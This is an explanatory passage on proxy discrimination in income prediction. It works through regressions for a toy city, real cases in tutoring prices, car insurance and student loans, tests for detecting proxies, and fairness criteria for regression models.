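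The blended estimates of 62 and 68 are both above 60. If the lender and the council used them, the lender would approve everyone and the council would give no grants. Poor residents of the second tract could then borrow money they might struggle to repay, and would lose a grant they needed.

Whom a model harms depends on what its user does with a high estimate. With property taxes, a lower estimate of a home's value usually means a smaller bill, so the lower assessments of homes in mostly Black areas in the 2026 study from the first section benefited owners there. A shop that charges more where it expects customers to be rich does the most harm to poor people in rich areas.

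### Tutoring prices by ZIP code

The best-documented cases involve prices and loans. In each, a firm based decisions about individuals partly on facts about a place or a school. None of the firms is known to have predicted income from racial shares or used a customer's race as an input.

In 2015 the test-preparation company The Princeton Review asked website visitors for a ZIP code before showing a price for online tutoring. Harvard students noticed that the price depended on the code. Larson, Mattu and Angwin then collected prices for ZIP codes across the country and matched them with census data for 26,892 areas in *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*. The most expensive package cost between $6,600 and $8,400.

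Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as other residents to live where The Princeton Review quoted one of its higher prices. Income did not fully explain the difference, since the ratio was 2.2 in areas with below-median incomes and 1.4 in areas above the median. ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review* gives the example of a ZIP code in Flushing, New York City, where 70.5% of residents were Asian. The company quoted the highest price there, although the median household income was $41,884.

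The company replied that it set prices by region, based on its costs and local competition, and that it charged the same price everywhere in New York City. It called any difference between groups incidental. The pattern fits that explanation, because the pricing regions were large and many Asian Americans live in expensive parts of the country. The results were similar without New York, although much of California also had higher prices. The ratios describe residents rather than customers, so they don't show how much extra Asian families paid.

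Whatever the reason for the prices, a low-income family in Flushing saw the same price as everyone else in the region. This is the first problem from the toy city, except that here the family loses money rather than being denied a loan.

### Car insurance in four American states

Insurers have long charged more for car insurance in many minority neighbourhoods, saying that claims cost more there. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, a 2017 investigation with Consumer Reports, tested that defence in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas, the only states that supplied claims data by ZIP code.

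ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* uses the same driver throughout, a 30-year-old female teacher with a clean record, excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry. It compares each company's price for her liability cover, which pays for harm to other people and their property, with insurers' average payout per insured car in the same ZIP code. It then estimates how prices rose with payouts, separately for minority and other ZIP codes.

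In Illinois, 33 of 34 car insurers charged over 10% more on average in minority ZIP codes than in other ZIP codes with similar payouts. So did 9 of 18 insurers in Texas and 8 of 21 in California, though only where payouts were high. For example, Geico charged the same driver $409 a year in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority part of Chicago, and $338 in the largely white Lake View area. Yet insurers had paid out less per car in East Garfield Park ($172 a year) than in Lake View ($216).

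The Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, responded that insurers do not collect information on race or discriminate by it. The insurance departments of California and Illinois criticized the method, and California's objected that one company's losses in a ZIP code can differ a lot from the average for all companies. Nationwide had disclosed its own losses in California, and when ProPublica used them instead of the state's figures, the gap for a Nationwide subsidiary rose from 14% to 21%. The other insurers did not publish comparable data, so ProPublica could answer the objection only for this company.

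The Illinois results also need care because the gap depends on the area compared. Allstate Indemnity charged 42% more in minority ZIP codes across the state, but only 1.5% more within Chicago. One reason is that state law requires each insurer to charge a single price for bodily injury cover throughout the city. Another may be that much of the statewide gap is between Chicago and the rest of Illinois, rather than between nearby neighbourhoods.

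In California, averaging across areas has hidden differences between them. If a ZIP code has too few claims for a reliable estimate, the state lets an insurer group it with neighbouring ones. The companies with the largest racial gaps in prices said in public filings that they did this. ProPublica found that the grouping often gave rural ZIP codes, where more residents tend to be white, a lower risk than the state's own estimate. Grouping may therefore have widened the racial gap in prices by making some white areas look safer than they were.

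### Car insurance in England and Wales

In 2022 Citizens Advice, a British charity, reported what it called an ethnicity penalty in car insurance. In 18,000 insurance costs reported by people who sought its help with debt, people of colour paid £250 a year more on average. The charity also commissioned 649 test quotes for invented customers in eight postcodes. Quotes were at least £280 higher where most residents were people of colour. The charity could not explain the difference by crime, deprivation, road accidents or population density.

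Ethnicity was not an input, and the charity acknowledged that insurers don't collect it. In The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, a spokesman for the Association of British Insurers said that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode would pay the same if their other risk factors matched. The same is true of the toy city's lender. But the price for the whole neighbourhood could still be too high, even if neighbours are treated equally.

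Eight postcodes are too few to settle that, and people seeking help with debt aren't typical drivers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, had much better data. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies for the regulator. They used each customer's postcode to find the ethnic composition of the surrounding area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents.

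Premiums were much higher in areas where more residents belonged to ethnic minorities. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the customer's age, policy details, whether the area was urban and, most importantly, the insurer's own estimate of what the policy would cost in claims. The last column below shows the remaining difference in four places, compared with a hypothetical area where everyone is white.

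| | Minority ethnic residents | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Luton's difference was almost £300 before the adjustment. The researchers were not certain what caused the remaining £28, but they suggested operating costs or risks that the estimates had missed.

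The result depends on the accuracy of the insurers' estimates. If those overstated the risk in minority areas, the analysis would count the excess as a legitimate difference in cost. Barakov and colleagues therefore compared the estimates with actual claims. The estimates were too high by a roughly constant amount in pounds across most areas, which is somewhat reassuring. But 53% of the figures for actual claims were missing or zero, so the check is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. ProPublica had avoided relying on insurers' estimates by using actual payouts, but it had only industry averages for nearly every company.

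Even an accurate estimate can pass on an older inequality. If poverty has led to more car theft in an area, careful drivers there also pay more for insurance. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change* (2025) describes University of Bristol research that collected over 1,000 quotes for one 40-year-old driver, changing only her address. Drivers in more deprived areas paid 15–20% more. This research was about deprivation, not ethnicity, but it shows how much an address alone can affect the price.

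Citizens Advice has since accepted that risk explains most of the difference. In a July 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, summarized in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up* (2026), it welcomed the FCA's research but was disappointed that nobody had followed up with help for people who face higher prices. The disagreement is now more about who should pay for the risk than whether insurers measure it correctly.

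### Student loans and school default rates

A college's average can be used much like a neighbourhood's. The US Department of Education publishes a cohort default rate for each college, which is the percentage of its borrowers who default on certain federal loans within three years of starting repayment. Two lenders used this rate when deciding whether to refinance individual graduates' loans.

From December 2015 to April 2021, SouthEast Bank in Tennessee automatically refused graduates of colleges with default rates above the national average. The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint, *United States v. SouthEast Bank* (2025), alleges that this rule made Black graduates with bachelor's degrees up to 4.31 times as likely to be ineligible as other graduates with bachelor's degrees. The rule excluded up to 84.4% of majority-Black colleges and at most 21.14% of other colleges.

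The bank applied the rule to everyone regardless of race. It did not look at the credit history of anyone whose college failed the test. A graduate of Morehouse College, a historically Black college in Georgia, could have a credit score of 790 and still not find the college on the bank's online form. A college's default rate was also a poor guide to the bank's applicants. According to the complaint, high default rates are typically due to students who leave without a degree, and the bank lent only to graduates.

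On the day the government filed its case against the bank, both parties asked a court to approve a settlement. No court ever ruled on the allegations. *United States v. SouthEast Bank* (Gibson, 2026) recounts that the government dropped the case in April 2025 and the bank withdrew from the settlement the same day.

In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a settlement with another lender, Earnest (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest's refinancing model scored applicants, and those with higher scores got better interest rates. Until September 2017, one input was the loan default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be denied loans or offered worse terms, but it did not say by how much. It did not allege that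 race was an input.

Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law. In its settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, it agreed to test its lending models every year for compliance with fair-lending law and to keep default rates and school rankings out of them.

The state also objected to how Earnest's staff had made decisions. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model, and they worked partly on the theory that certain degrees and jobs predicted a high future income. Someone with a job at a top law firm could get better terms than their score warranted. The state alleged that Earnest later designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the staff's guesses about who would earn well could have affected applicants no underwriter had assessed.

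## Does removing the racial shares remove their influence?

Suppose the toy city's lender responds to complaints by replacing the racial share in its table with a column that records only each applicant's tract, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Least squares now fits the line 77 − 24*t*, where *t* is the new column. The predictions are still 77 and 53, so the lender refuses the same people as before.

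A city with hundreds of tracts would have the same problem. A model with an identifier for every tract predicts each tract's own mean income, and the racial share can't improve on that because it is the same for everyone in a tract. Identifiers fail for tracts missing from the original data, so predicting income there requires inputs that carry over from place to place, such as rent.

### How rent takes over the share's weight

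Add two tracts to the toy city, so that it has four of equal size. Incomes are in thousands of dollars, and *x* is the typical monthly rent in hundreds of dollars. In all four tracts, mean income is exactly

63 − 20*s* + *x*

Among tracts with the same racial mix, an extra $100 of rent therefore goes with an extra $1,000 of income.

| | Original first tract | New tract, mostly A | New tract, mostly B | Original second tract |
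|---|---|---|---|---|
| B share (*s*) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Monthly rent | $1,600 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $800 |
| Mean income | 77 | 73 | 57 | 53 |
| Prediction from rent alone | 77 | 65 | 65 | 53 |

The bottom row comes from a regression that omits the share and fits the line 29 + 3*x*. Omitting the share triples the weight on rent.

A short derivation explains why. Let the full regression be

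income = β₀ + β*ₛ*s + β*ₓ*x + ε

A regression on rent alone gives rent the weight Cov(*x*, income) ÷ Var(*x*). The covariance, Cov, is positive if two quantities tend to be high in the same places and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. The variance, Var, measures how widely a quantity is spread. Substituting the full regression for income gives

weight on *x* without *s* = β*ₓ* + β*ₛ* × Cov(*x*, *s*) ÷ Var(*x*)

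The error ε drops out because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the inputs.

In this city the covariance is −0.8 and the variance is 8, so the ratio is −0.1. Each extra $100 of rent goes with a B share 10 percentage points lower. The weight on rent becomes 1 + (−20) × (−0.1) = 3. The extra 2 is omitted-variable bias, though "bias" is slightly misleading here because 3 is the best possible weight for predicting income from rent alone. The second section described the reverse case, in which the share's weight includes the influence of another missing input.

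Deleting the racial share has had some effect, since the average prediction for the two mostly-B tracts is now 12 below the average for the two mostly-A tracts, compared with a real gap of 20. But if the modeller had estimated the model with the share and then left it out when predicting, rent would have kept its original weight of 1 and the gap would be only 4. The other 8, two-thirds of the predicted gap, is the share's influence coming through rent.

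Removing the share would leave the weight on rent unchanged only if rent were uncorrelated with the share or the share's own weight were zero. Segregation makes a zero correlation unlikely. The share's weight could be zero if the table included whatever makes mostly-B tracts poorer. If several inputs remain, each one's weight shifts by β*ₛ* times its weight in a regression that predicts the share from all of those inputs.

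### Inputs with no bearing on income

Rent has some connection with income in this city even among tracts with the same racial mix. Other inputs may have none. Suppose a radio station reaches 30% of residents in the two mostly-A tracts and 70% in the two mostly-B tracts, and that listening to it has no effect on anyone's income. If the lender adds the station's audience, *z*, to the table, the regression becomes

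73 − 40*z* + *x*

This predicts all four tracts exactly. The weight on rent is back to 1 and the gap is back to 20, so the audience column has the same effect on the predictions as the racial share did.

Under the US Federal Reserve's definition, as Sharma (2026) describes it in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, an input is a proxy only if its association with the outcome arises entirely through the protected attribute. That definition would cover the radio station but not rent. Sharma objects that it can make the same input a proxy in one model and not in another, however much the input reveals about race.

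One way to apply the distinction is to fit the model with and without race and see how much an input's weight changes. The weight on rent falls from 3 to 1 when the share is added back, so two-thirds of it came from standing in for the share. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) traces this test back at least to a report by the Federal Trade Commission and points out where it can mislead. If two inputs are identical, ridge regression, a variant of least squares that discourages large weights, will split the weight equally between them. When either is missing, the other's weight doubles, so each appears to be a proxy for the other. Similarly, the radio audience tracks the share perfectly, so ordinary least squares can't determine how to divide the weight between them, and an analyst would have to know that radio stations don't determine incomes.

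### What counts as proxy discrimination

Almost everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but people define it differently. Tschantz breaks the published definitions into their components. The weakest is capacity, meaning how well an input can reveal the protected attribute. A definition that required only capacity would count most inputs as proxies, because most facts about people are at least slightly correlated with race. Capacity also depends on the population. An input could be unrelated to race worldwide, closely related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and closely related in Atlanta.

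Stricter definitions also require that the model uses the input, that its predictions differ by group, or that it uses the input because of what the input reveals. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) take the last approach in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They count a neutral practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if the practice is useful at least partly because of that unequal effect.

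Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer whose algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for cancer risk. The group probably attracts people with a family history of cancer, so membership predicts claims because it indicates genetic risk. They would call this proxy discrimination by genetics. They would probably not call it proxy discrimination by race, even though most of the people paying more would be Black, because membership would predict claims just as well if the insurer already knew everyone's race.

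A medical example from Tschantz makes a similar point. A test for the sickle-cell gene is associated with race, but it would be odd to object to a doctor using it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. The definitions classify the cases so far as follows:

| | Rent, once the share is gone | Radio audience | Sickle-cell test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can reveal race | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Useful partly because it reveals race | Yes | Yes | No |
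| Useful only because it reveals race | No | Yes | No |

Rent is the difficult case, and most inputs to an income model are like it. Tschantz concludes that no single definition of a proxy is correct and that banning everything that fits the loosest definitions would prohibit almost all classification.

The remedy depends on why the protected trait predicts the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz imagine an employer who needs tall workers but has no record of applicants' heights. An algorithm might infer applicants' sex from their Netflix viewing, because sex predicts height. Recording heights would solve the problem. More data would not help where the trait itself is the cause. The gene for Huntington's disease determines who develops it, so if an algorithm lacked the test result, substitutes such as visits to a support group's website would always improve its predictions. Other causes are known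 but hard to measure. Sex helps predict car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers had little direct information about care until they could record people's driving.

Racial shares probably predict income for several reasons. Schooling is easy to measure, so including it should reduce a model's reliance on proxies for race. Discrimination by local employers is much harder to measure, and a model without that information can still gain accuracy from any variable correlated with racial shares.

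### Many weak clues

Deleting the racial shares and their obvious proxies may not remove their influence, because the same information can be spread over many columns that each reveal little, which researchers call redundant encoding. Barocas and Selbst warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that the surprising patterns algorithms find may simply be existing patterns of exclusion. Proxies are one of the five routes to unintended discrimination they identify, as listed by Zuiderveen Borgesius in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), a study for the Council of Europe.

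Inputs that each predict group membership weakly could together predict it well. Suppose two groups are the same size, and each yes-or-no input is true for 55% of one group and 45% of the other. Guessing someone's group from a single input is right 55% of the time. Choosing the group that most of 100 such inputs point to is right about 84% of the time, and with 500 inputs it is right about 99% of the time. This assumes that each input provides independent evidence, so 500 copies of the same column would still be right only 55% of the time.

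Real inputs reveal race only partly. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tried to infer race from the health records of about 5.2 million American patients who had reported it. They started with names and addresses, then added over 1,000 other features, including diagnoses, allergies, procedures and insurance plans. The extra features added little information about race, and the estimates still contained substantial error.

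That is evidence against the idea that a big enough dataset always reveals race. It is less reassuring for a lender, because names and addresses had already provided much of the information and financial records may reveal more than medical ones. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of Boston mortgage applications in which the usual inputs for pricing credit predicted race better than ZIP codes did, so a lender who deleted only the ZIP code would have removed the weaker predictor.

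### Searching a regression for proxies

The simplest way to look for proxies is to check each input's correlation with race. Correlation picks up only straight-line relationships, so some analysts prefer mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Checking inputs one at a time can still miss combinations that predict race, so an analyst can also train a second model to predict race from all the inputs together. If that model succeeds, the inputs contain information about race, but the original model doesn't necessarily use it.

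At the 2018 NeurIPS conference, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, presented a method that examines the regression itself. A linear prediction is a sum of terms, each consisting of an input multiplied by its weight. The method takes some fraction of each term, anywhere from none to all of it, and adds these up to form a component, *P*. It then calculates

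association = Cov(*P*, *Z*)² ÷ (Var(*P*) × Var(*Z*))

influence = Var(*P*) ÷ Var(prediction)

where *Z* is race. Association is the squared correlation between the component and race, and influence is the component's variance relative to that of the whole prediction. A component is a proxy if both exceed thresholds set by the analyst. An optimization program searches the possible fractions for the most influential component that is associated closely enough with race.

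In the toy model with rent and radio, the rent term has an association of 0.5 with the racial share but an influence of only 0.08. The radio term has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.62, so an analyst would rightly worry more about the radio term.

Yeom and colleagues applied the method to the Communities and Crime table from the first section. They deleted the columns that directly measure race and those with missing data, then fitted a regression to predict violent crime from the remaining 90. They measured race as the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents. The column most closely associated with this measure had an association of 0.73, but a combination of 58 columns reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. The model's predictions were also more closely associated with race (0.65) than actual crime rates were (0.48).

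The regression predicted crime, so these figures don't apply directly to income. But an income model might use many of the same measures, and the result shows that weak clues can combine in a table of places.

Another component in the same model had an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied far more than the predictions, but other inputs cancelled out most of its effect. Some definitions count any use of a proxy, while others, Tschantz notes, exempt a model if the effects cancel out.

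The method can also find that a model has no influential proxy for race. The Chicago police had a system that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Yeom and colleagues approximated it with a regression on the same eight inputs, using records for 290,085 people, and found that no component with much influence was more than very weakly associated with race.

An analyst can exempt one input that has a good reason to be in the model. For Chicago this was gang membership, which accounted for much of the small amount of proxy use. Education would be an obvious candidate in an income model. The other inputs must still not form a proxy on their own, and any combination that includes the exempt input must not be much more closely associated with race than that input is alone. In the crime model, exempting any single input made little difference because related inputs could take its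 place.

### The most revealing value of an input

An average measure such as correlation can hide individual values that strongly predict group membership. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group makes up 20% of the population, and 1% of people have a certain characteristic. About 83% of the people with that characteristic belong to the group, yet its correlation with membership is only 0.16.

Sharma's test therefore looks for the part of an input's range where group membership is most concentrated. For an input with categories, it finds the group's share of the people in each category and takes the highest. For a numerical input, it first divides people into equal-sized bins, such as tenths. The input is a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold *T*:

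*T* = *B*π ÷ (1 − π + *B*π)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and *B* is a Bayes factor, the number of times as common the value must be among members of the group as among everyone else. This formula makes the test equally strict for large and small groups. A fixed threshold of 95% would instead require the value to be 19 times as common among members if the group were half the population, but 614 times as common if the group were 3%.

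Sharma looked for proxies for race in an older census dataset and found that being born in Haiti was a proxy for being Black, and being born in China, India or Vietnam was a proxy for being Asian. Mutual information was less useful. Its value for being Asian was higher with birth in the United States than with birth in any of those countries, because it averages over everyone and far more people were born in the United States.

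The test's result depends heavily on *B*, which Sharma leaves the user to choose. In the toy city, 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in the second tract, so the Bayes factor is 9. The tract identifier would therefore fail at *B* = 3 and pass at *B* = 19, both values that Sharma uses as illustrations, even though it alone determines who gets a loan. He suggests that lenders could choose *B* based on inputs that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. This is practical, but it would make existing practice part of the standard.

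Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has patent applications pending on parts of the method. Upstart has a commercial interest in the second half of the proposal, which is that lenders adjust suspect inputs instead of deleting them.

The adjustment adds a correction to each person's value for the suspect input. A separate model calculates the correction from the other inputs, and it learns to reduce the concentration of the group while keeping the corrections small. It needs people's race during training but not afterwards. (Whether the law permits even that much use of race is unsettled.)

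The income experiment used 2018 ACSIncome records for California to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. The suspect input was education, measured on a 24-level scale. People whose race was recorded as "some other race alone" made up 11.7% of the records but about 29% of people without a high-school diploma, just over the 28% threshold for *B* = 3.

Sharma measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who earns over $50,000 above a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Deleting education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The table shows how much of education's contribution remained under some of the alternatives.

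| Version of education | Highest concentration of the group | Contribution kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 100% |
| Neural network, mild adjustment | 24% | 89% |
| Neural network, medium adjustment | 16% | 77% |
| Neural network, strong adjustment | 14% | 51% |
| Random noise added | 26% | 11% |
| Deleted | 11% | 0% |

The adjustments were clearly better than adding noise. An even lighter adjustment kept almost all of education's contribution but barely reduced the concentration. A second type of model, built from decision trees, gave similar results. The adjustments could reduce accuracy only slightly, since education's whole contribution was about 0.01. The other inputs presumably supplied much of the missing information.

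These results show what education reveals about race and how well the model ranks people, but not whether the gap in predicted income between groups shrank. The test also checks only one input at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that inputs that pass individually can still reveal race when combined.

Lenders also often have to estimate people's race. If they do so from surnames and neighbourhoods, the test doesn't work for ZIP codes, because the estimate already depends on where people live. Uncertain estimates also make concentrations look lower than they are. In Sharma's example, a true concentration of 95% appears as 86%, so the threshold must be lowered too.

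### What is lost when education counts as a proxy

At *B* = 3, a lender would classify education as a racial proxy even though about seven in ten Californians without a diploma belonged to other groups. Education also affects what people earn, and deleting it can hurt the people the deletion is meant to protect.

Suppose that in the version of the two-tract city where incomes are either 90 or 40, everyone who earns 90 has a degree and nobody else does. The lender still approves anyone with a predicted income of at least 60.

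| Inputs | Approved in A | Approved in B | B's high earners refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree and tract | 80% | 20% | None |
| Tract only | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 100% | 100% | None |

People in B are four times as likely as people in A to lack a degree, so degrees can reveal race. But degrees can also help the lender distinguish B's high earners from their neighbours. If a reviewer deletes degrees but keeps the tract, the lender refuses nine in ten of those high earners. If the reviewer deletes both, everyone gets a prediction of 65, and the lender approves many people who may be unable to repay.

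A consistent test has an advantage over case-by-case judgement here. The tract has a Bayes factor of 9 and the degree has a Bayes factor of 4, so a threshold between them would remove the tract and keep the degree. Reviewers judging case by case could easily do the opposite if they thought of location as ordinary business information.

Keeping education in the model also has a drawback. If B residents had worse schools, a model that uses degrees passes that disadvantage on to their predicted incomes. As with unfair pay in the previous section, this matters less to a lender estimating who can repay than to a scholarship fund looking for talent.

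Adjustment is a compromise, but the adjusted column no longer records anyone's actual schooling. Two people who both left school without a diploma can have different values because their other inputs differ. A lender would find that hard to explain to a rejected applicant.

### Language models

A language model can also estimate a person's income from a job application or a conversation. This text has no race column to delete, but a name, home town, dialect or degree from Morehouse College may reveal the person's race. The associations between those clues and income come mostly from the model's training text. A lender that only uses the model can't refit it without those clues, as it could with a regression.

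Software can find clues in text that people miss. Cheng and colleagues describe a study of clinical notes from Boston and New York in which models distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of up to 0.83. More than 40 doctors couldn't identify patients' race from the same notes.

A model may be able to infer race without using it to estimate income. Experimenters can test whether it uses race by changing only a name or dialect, as in the job-application experiments from the second section. Experiments on dialect suggest that language models act on such clues. Sharma cites work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. Kondapally and colleagues found that the bias grew when a model compared texts in different dialects, as a lender might when ranking applicants. Both studies concern bias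 in general, so they don't show how much a dialect would lower an income estimate.

Sharma also cites an argument by Anthis and colleagues that general-purpose language models can't satisfy fairness through unawareness, partly because they can infer group membership from what people write. Sharma suggests screening the text before it reaches the model. One program would estimate how strongly a passage reveals the writer's group, and another would rewrite the revealing passages, for instance by removing references to race or converting dialect into standard English.

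Researchers have not yet tested thoroughly whether such rewriting preserves meaning. It also has the same problem as deleting education. Removing "Morehouse College" from an application hides a strong clue to the applicant's race, but it also hides one of the best reasons to predict a high income, unless the rewrite says that the applicant has a degree.

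## How can fairness be measured when the prediction is an income?

A lender who deletes a proxy or rewrites applications still needs to measure whether the income estimates have become fairer. Researchers developed most fairness criteria for yes-or-no decisions, where they can count the mistakes in each group. An income estimate can be too high or too low by any amount, so each criterion needs restating.

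In the formulas below, *Y* is a person's actual income, *Ŷ* is the predicted income, and E[*Ŷ* | A] is the average prediction for members of group A. Incomes are in thousands of dollars. The examples use the two-tract toy city, where the model predicts 77 for one tract and 53 for the other. In version one, everyone earns either 90 or 40, and in each tract the average is 80 for A and 50 for B. In version two, everyone earns exactly what the model predicts.

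### Comparing predictions

Demographic parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group:

P(*Ŷ* ≤ *t* | A) = P(*Ŷ* ≤ *t* | B) for every income *t*

A weaker form requires only equal averages, E[*Ŷ* | A] = E[*Ŷ* | B]. The toy city's predictions fail both forms, averaging 74.6 for A and 55.4 for B, a gap of 19.2. The gap is the same in both versions because the formula doesn't use actual incomes.

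Equal average predictions do little to prevent unequal approval rates if someone later applies a cut-off. Suppose a model predicted 65 for everyone in group A, 40 for half of group B and 90 for the other half. Both groups would average 65, but a lender with a cut-off of 60 would approve all of A and half of B. *Fair Regression* (2019) points out that if the groups' full distributions of predictions match, their approval rates match at every cut-off.

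Some differences in predictions may seem justified, for instance if one group has more schooling. Conditional parity therefore compares only people who share a legitimate characteristic, *L*:

P(*Ŷ* ≤ *t* | *L*, A) = P(*Ŷ* ≤ *t* | *L*, B)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that analysts can make other group criteria conditional in the same way. The result depends heavily on which factor counts as legitimate. If *L* is the tract, the toy city passes, because people in the same tract always get the same prediction. If *L* is having a degree, however, and everyone who earns 90 has one, predictions for graduates average 74.6 in A and 55.4 in B, because nine in ten of B's graduates live in the second tract. The British insurers relied on the more favourable kind of comparison to defend their postcode prices.

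*L* can also be actual income. The criterion, known as separation or equalized odds, then requires people who earn the same to get the same predictions whatever their group. A simpler form compares averages:

E[*Ŷ* | *Y* = *y*, A] = E[*Ŷ* | *Y* = *y*, B] for every income *y*

In version one, the gap is 19.2 among people who earn 90 and among people who earn 40. Version two passes because its predictions are exact. Real data are harder to check because very few people earn exactly the same amount. *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (2020) explains that an analyst has to assume a shape for the distributions or estimate them numerically, which is why some researchers use averages instead.

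### Comparing errors

The remaining group criteria compare predictions with actual incomes. Equal average error requires

E[*Ŷ* − *Y* | A] = E[*Ŷ* − *Y* | B]

so that the model doesn't overestimate one group relative to the other. Equal error size ignores the direction of each mistake:

E[|*Ŷ* − *Y*| | A] = E[|*Ŷ* − *Y*| | B]

Calibration within groups requires people who get a particular prediction to earn that amount on average, in each group separately:

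E[*Y* | *Ŷ* = *p*, A] = E[*Y* | *Ŷ* = *p*, B] = *p* for every prediction *p*

| | Version one, A | Version one, B | Version two, A | Version two, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean actual income | 80 | 50 | 74.6 | 55.4 |
| Mean prediction | 74.6 | 55.4 | 74.6 | 55.4 |
| Average error | −5.4 | +5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error size | 19.2 | 19.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean income of those predicted 77 | 80 | 50 | 77 | 77 |
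| Mean income of those predicted 53 | 80 | 50 | 53 | 53 |

Version one passes on error size but fails on average error, so a report that gave only the size of the errors would miss that they run in opposite directions. The error size is close to the prediction gap only by coincidence. Expressed as percentages, the errors would look larger for B than for A, because 5.4 is about 7% of A's average income and 11% of B's.

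If a model predicts one group's incomes better than another's, the easiest way to equalize the size of their errors is to make the better predictions worse. *Fair Regression* instead proposes bounded group loss, which sets a maximum average error for every group. If a group's error exceeds the limit, the remedy is to collect more data on that group or find more informative inputs. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) repeats the argument that this avoids lowering accuracy for everyone to match the group that is hardest to predict.

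Calibration is stricter than a zero average error. If a model predicts 90 for half of a group and 70 for the other half, and both halves average 80, the average error is zero but neither prediction is right. A model can also be calibrated for the whole population without being calibrated for each group. In version one, the people with a prediction of 77 do earn 77 on average, but only because their tract is nine-tenths A, who average 80, and one-tenth B, who average 50.

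*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes a claim often made by supporters of calibration, that it makes a prediction mean the same thing whatever a person's group, because everyone belongs to many groups at once. Suppose that the B residents of the second tract in version two were half men, who earned 63, and half women, who earned 43. The prediction of 53 would still be calibrated for B as a whole but 10 too high for B women. An analyst can check B women separately, but they can be divided further by age, schooling or anything else until the groups are too small to measure.

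### Comparing individuals

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. In symbols, for two people *i* and *j*,

|*Ŷᵢ* − *Ŷⱼ*| ≤ *K* × *d*(*i*, *j*)

where *d* measures how different the two people are and *K* is a constant that sets how strict the rule is. The difficulty is choosing *d*. If similarity means living in the same tract, the toy city passes. If it means earning the same, version one fails, because two people who both earn 90 can get predictions of 77 and 53.

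*A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) bases similarity on actual outcomes. It pairs members of different groups who have similar outcomes and penalizes differences between their predictions. Among version one's pairs of A and B residents who both earn 90, the A resident's prediction is 24 higher in 81% of pairs, the B resident's is 24 higher in 1%, and the predictions are equal in the other 18%. The paper's individual penalty squares each difference before averaging, so the 1% adds to the total (0.82 × 24² = 472). Its group penalty averages before squaring, so the 1% cancels some of the 81% and lowers the total (19.2² = 369). The group penalty therefore lets unfair treatment of some A residents offset unfair treatment of B residents.

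Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proved that individual fairness also limits how much the size of errors can differ between groups. But the limit loosens as the groups' data become less alike, so the guarantee is weakest in a segregated city.

Counterfactual fairness asks whether a person's prediction would have been the same if that person had belonged to the other group:

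P(*Ŷ* if in A ≤ *t* | this person's data) = P(*Ŷ* if in B ≤ *t* | this person's data)

The answer requires a causal account of race, which raises the difficulties described in the second section. Suppose a member of group A lives in the first tract. If this person would have had the same address had they been born into group B, the prediction stays at 77 and the model passes. If they would probably have grown up and stayed in the second tract, the prediction would probably have been 53 and the model fails. The table of incomes is consistent with both possibilities.

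### Why parity costs accuracy

The average predictions, incomes and errors in the toy city are linked by simple arithmetic. Taking A minus B each time,

gap in predictions = gap in actual incomes + gap in average errors

In version one this is 19.2 = 30 − 10.8, and in version two it is 19.2 = 19.2 + 0. If actual incomes differ between groups, removing the gap in predictions must therefore create a gap in average errors or widen an existing one. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a similar result for yes-or-no outcomes. If the outcome occurs more often in one group than in another, there must be a gap in scores, a gap in calibration or both.

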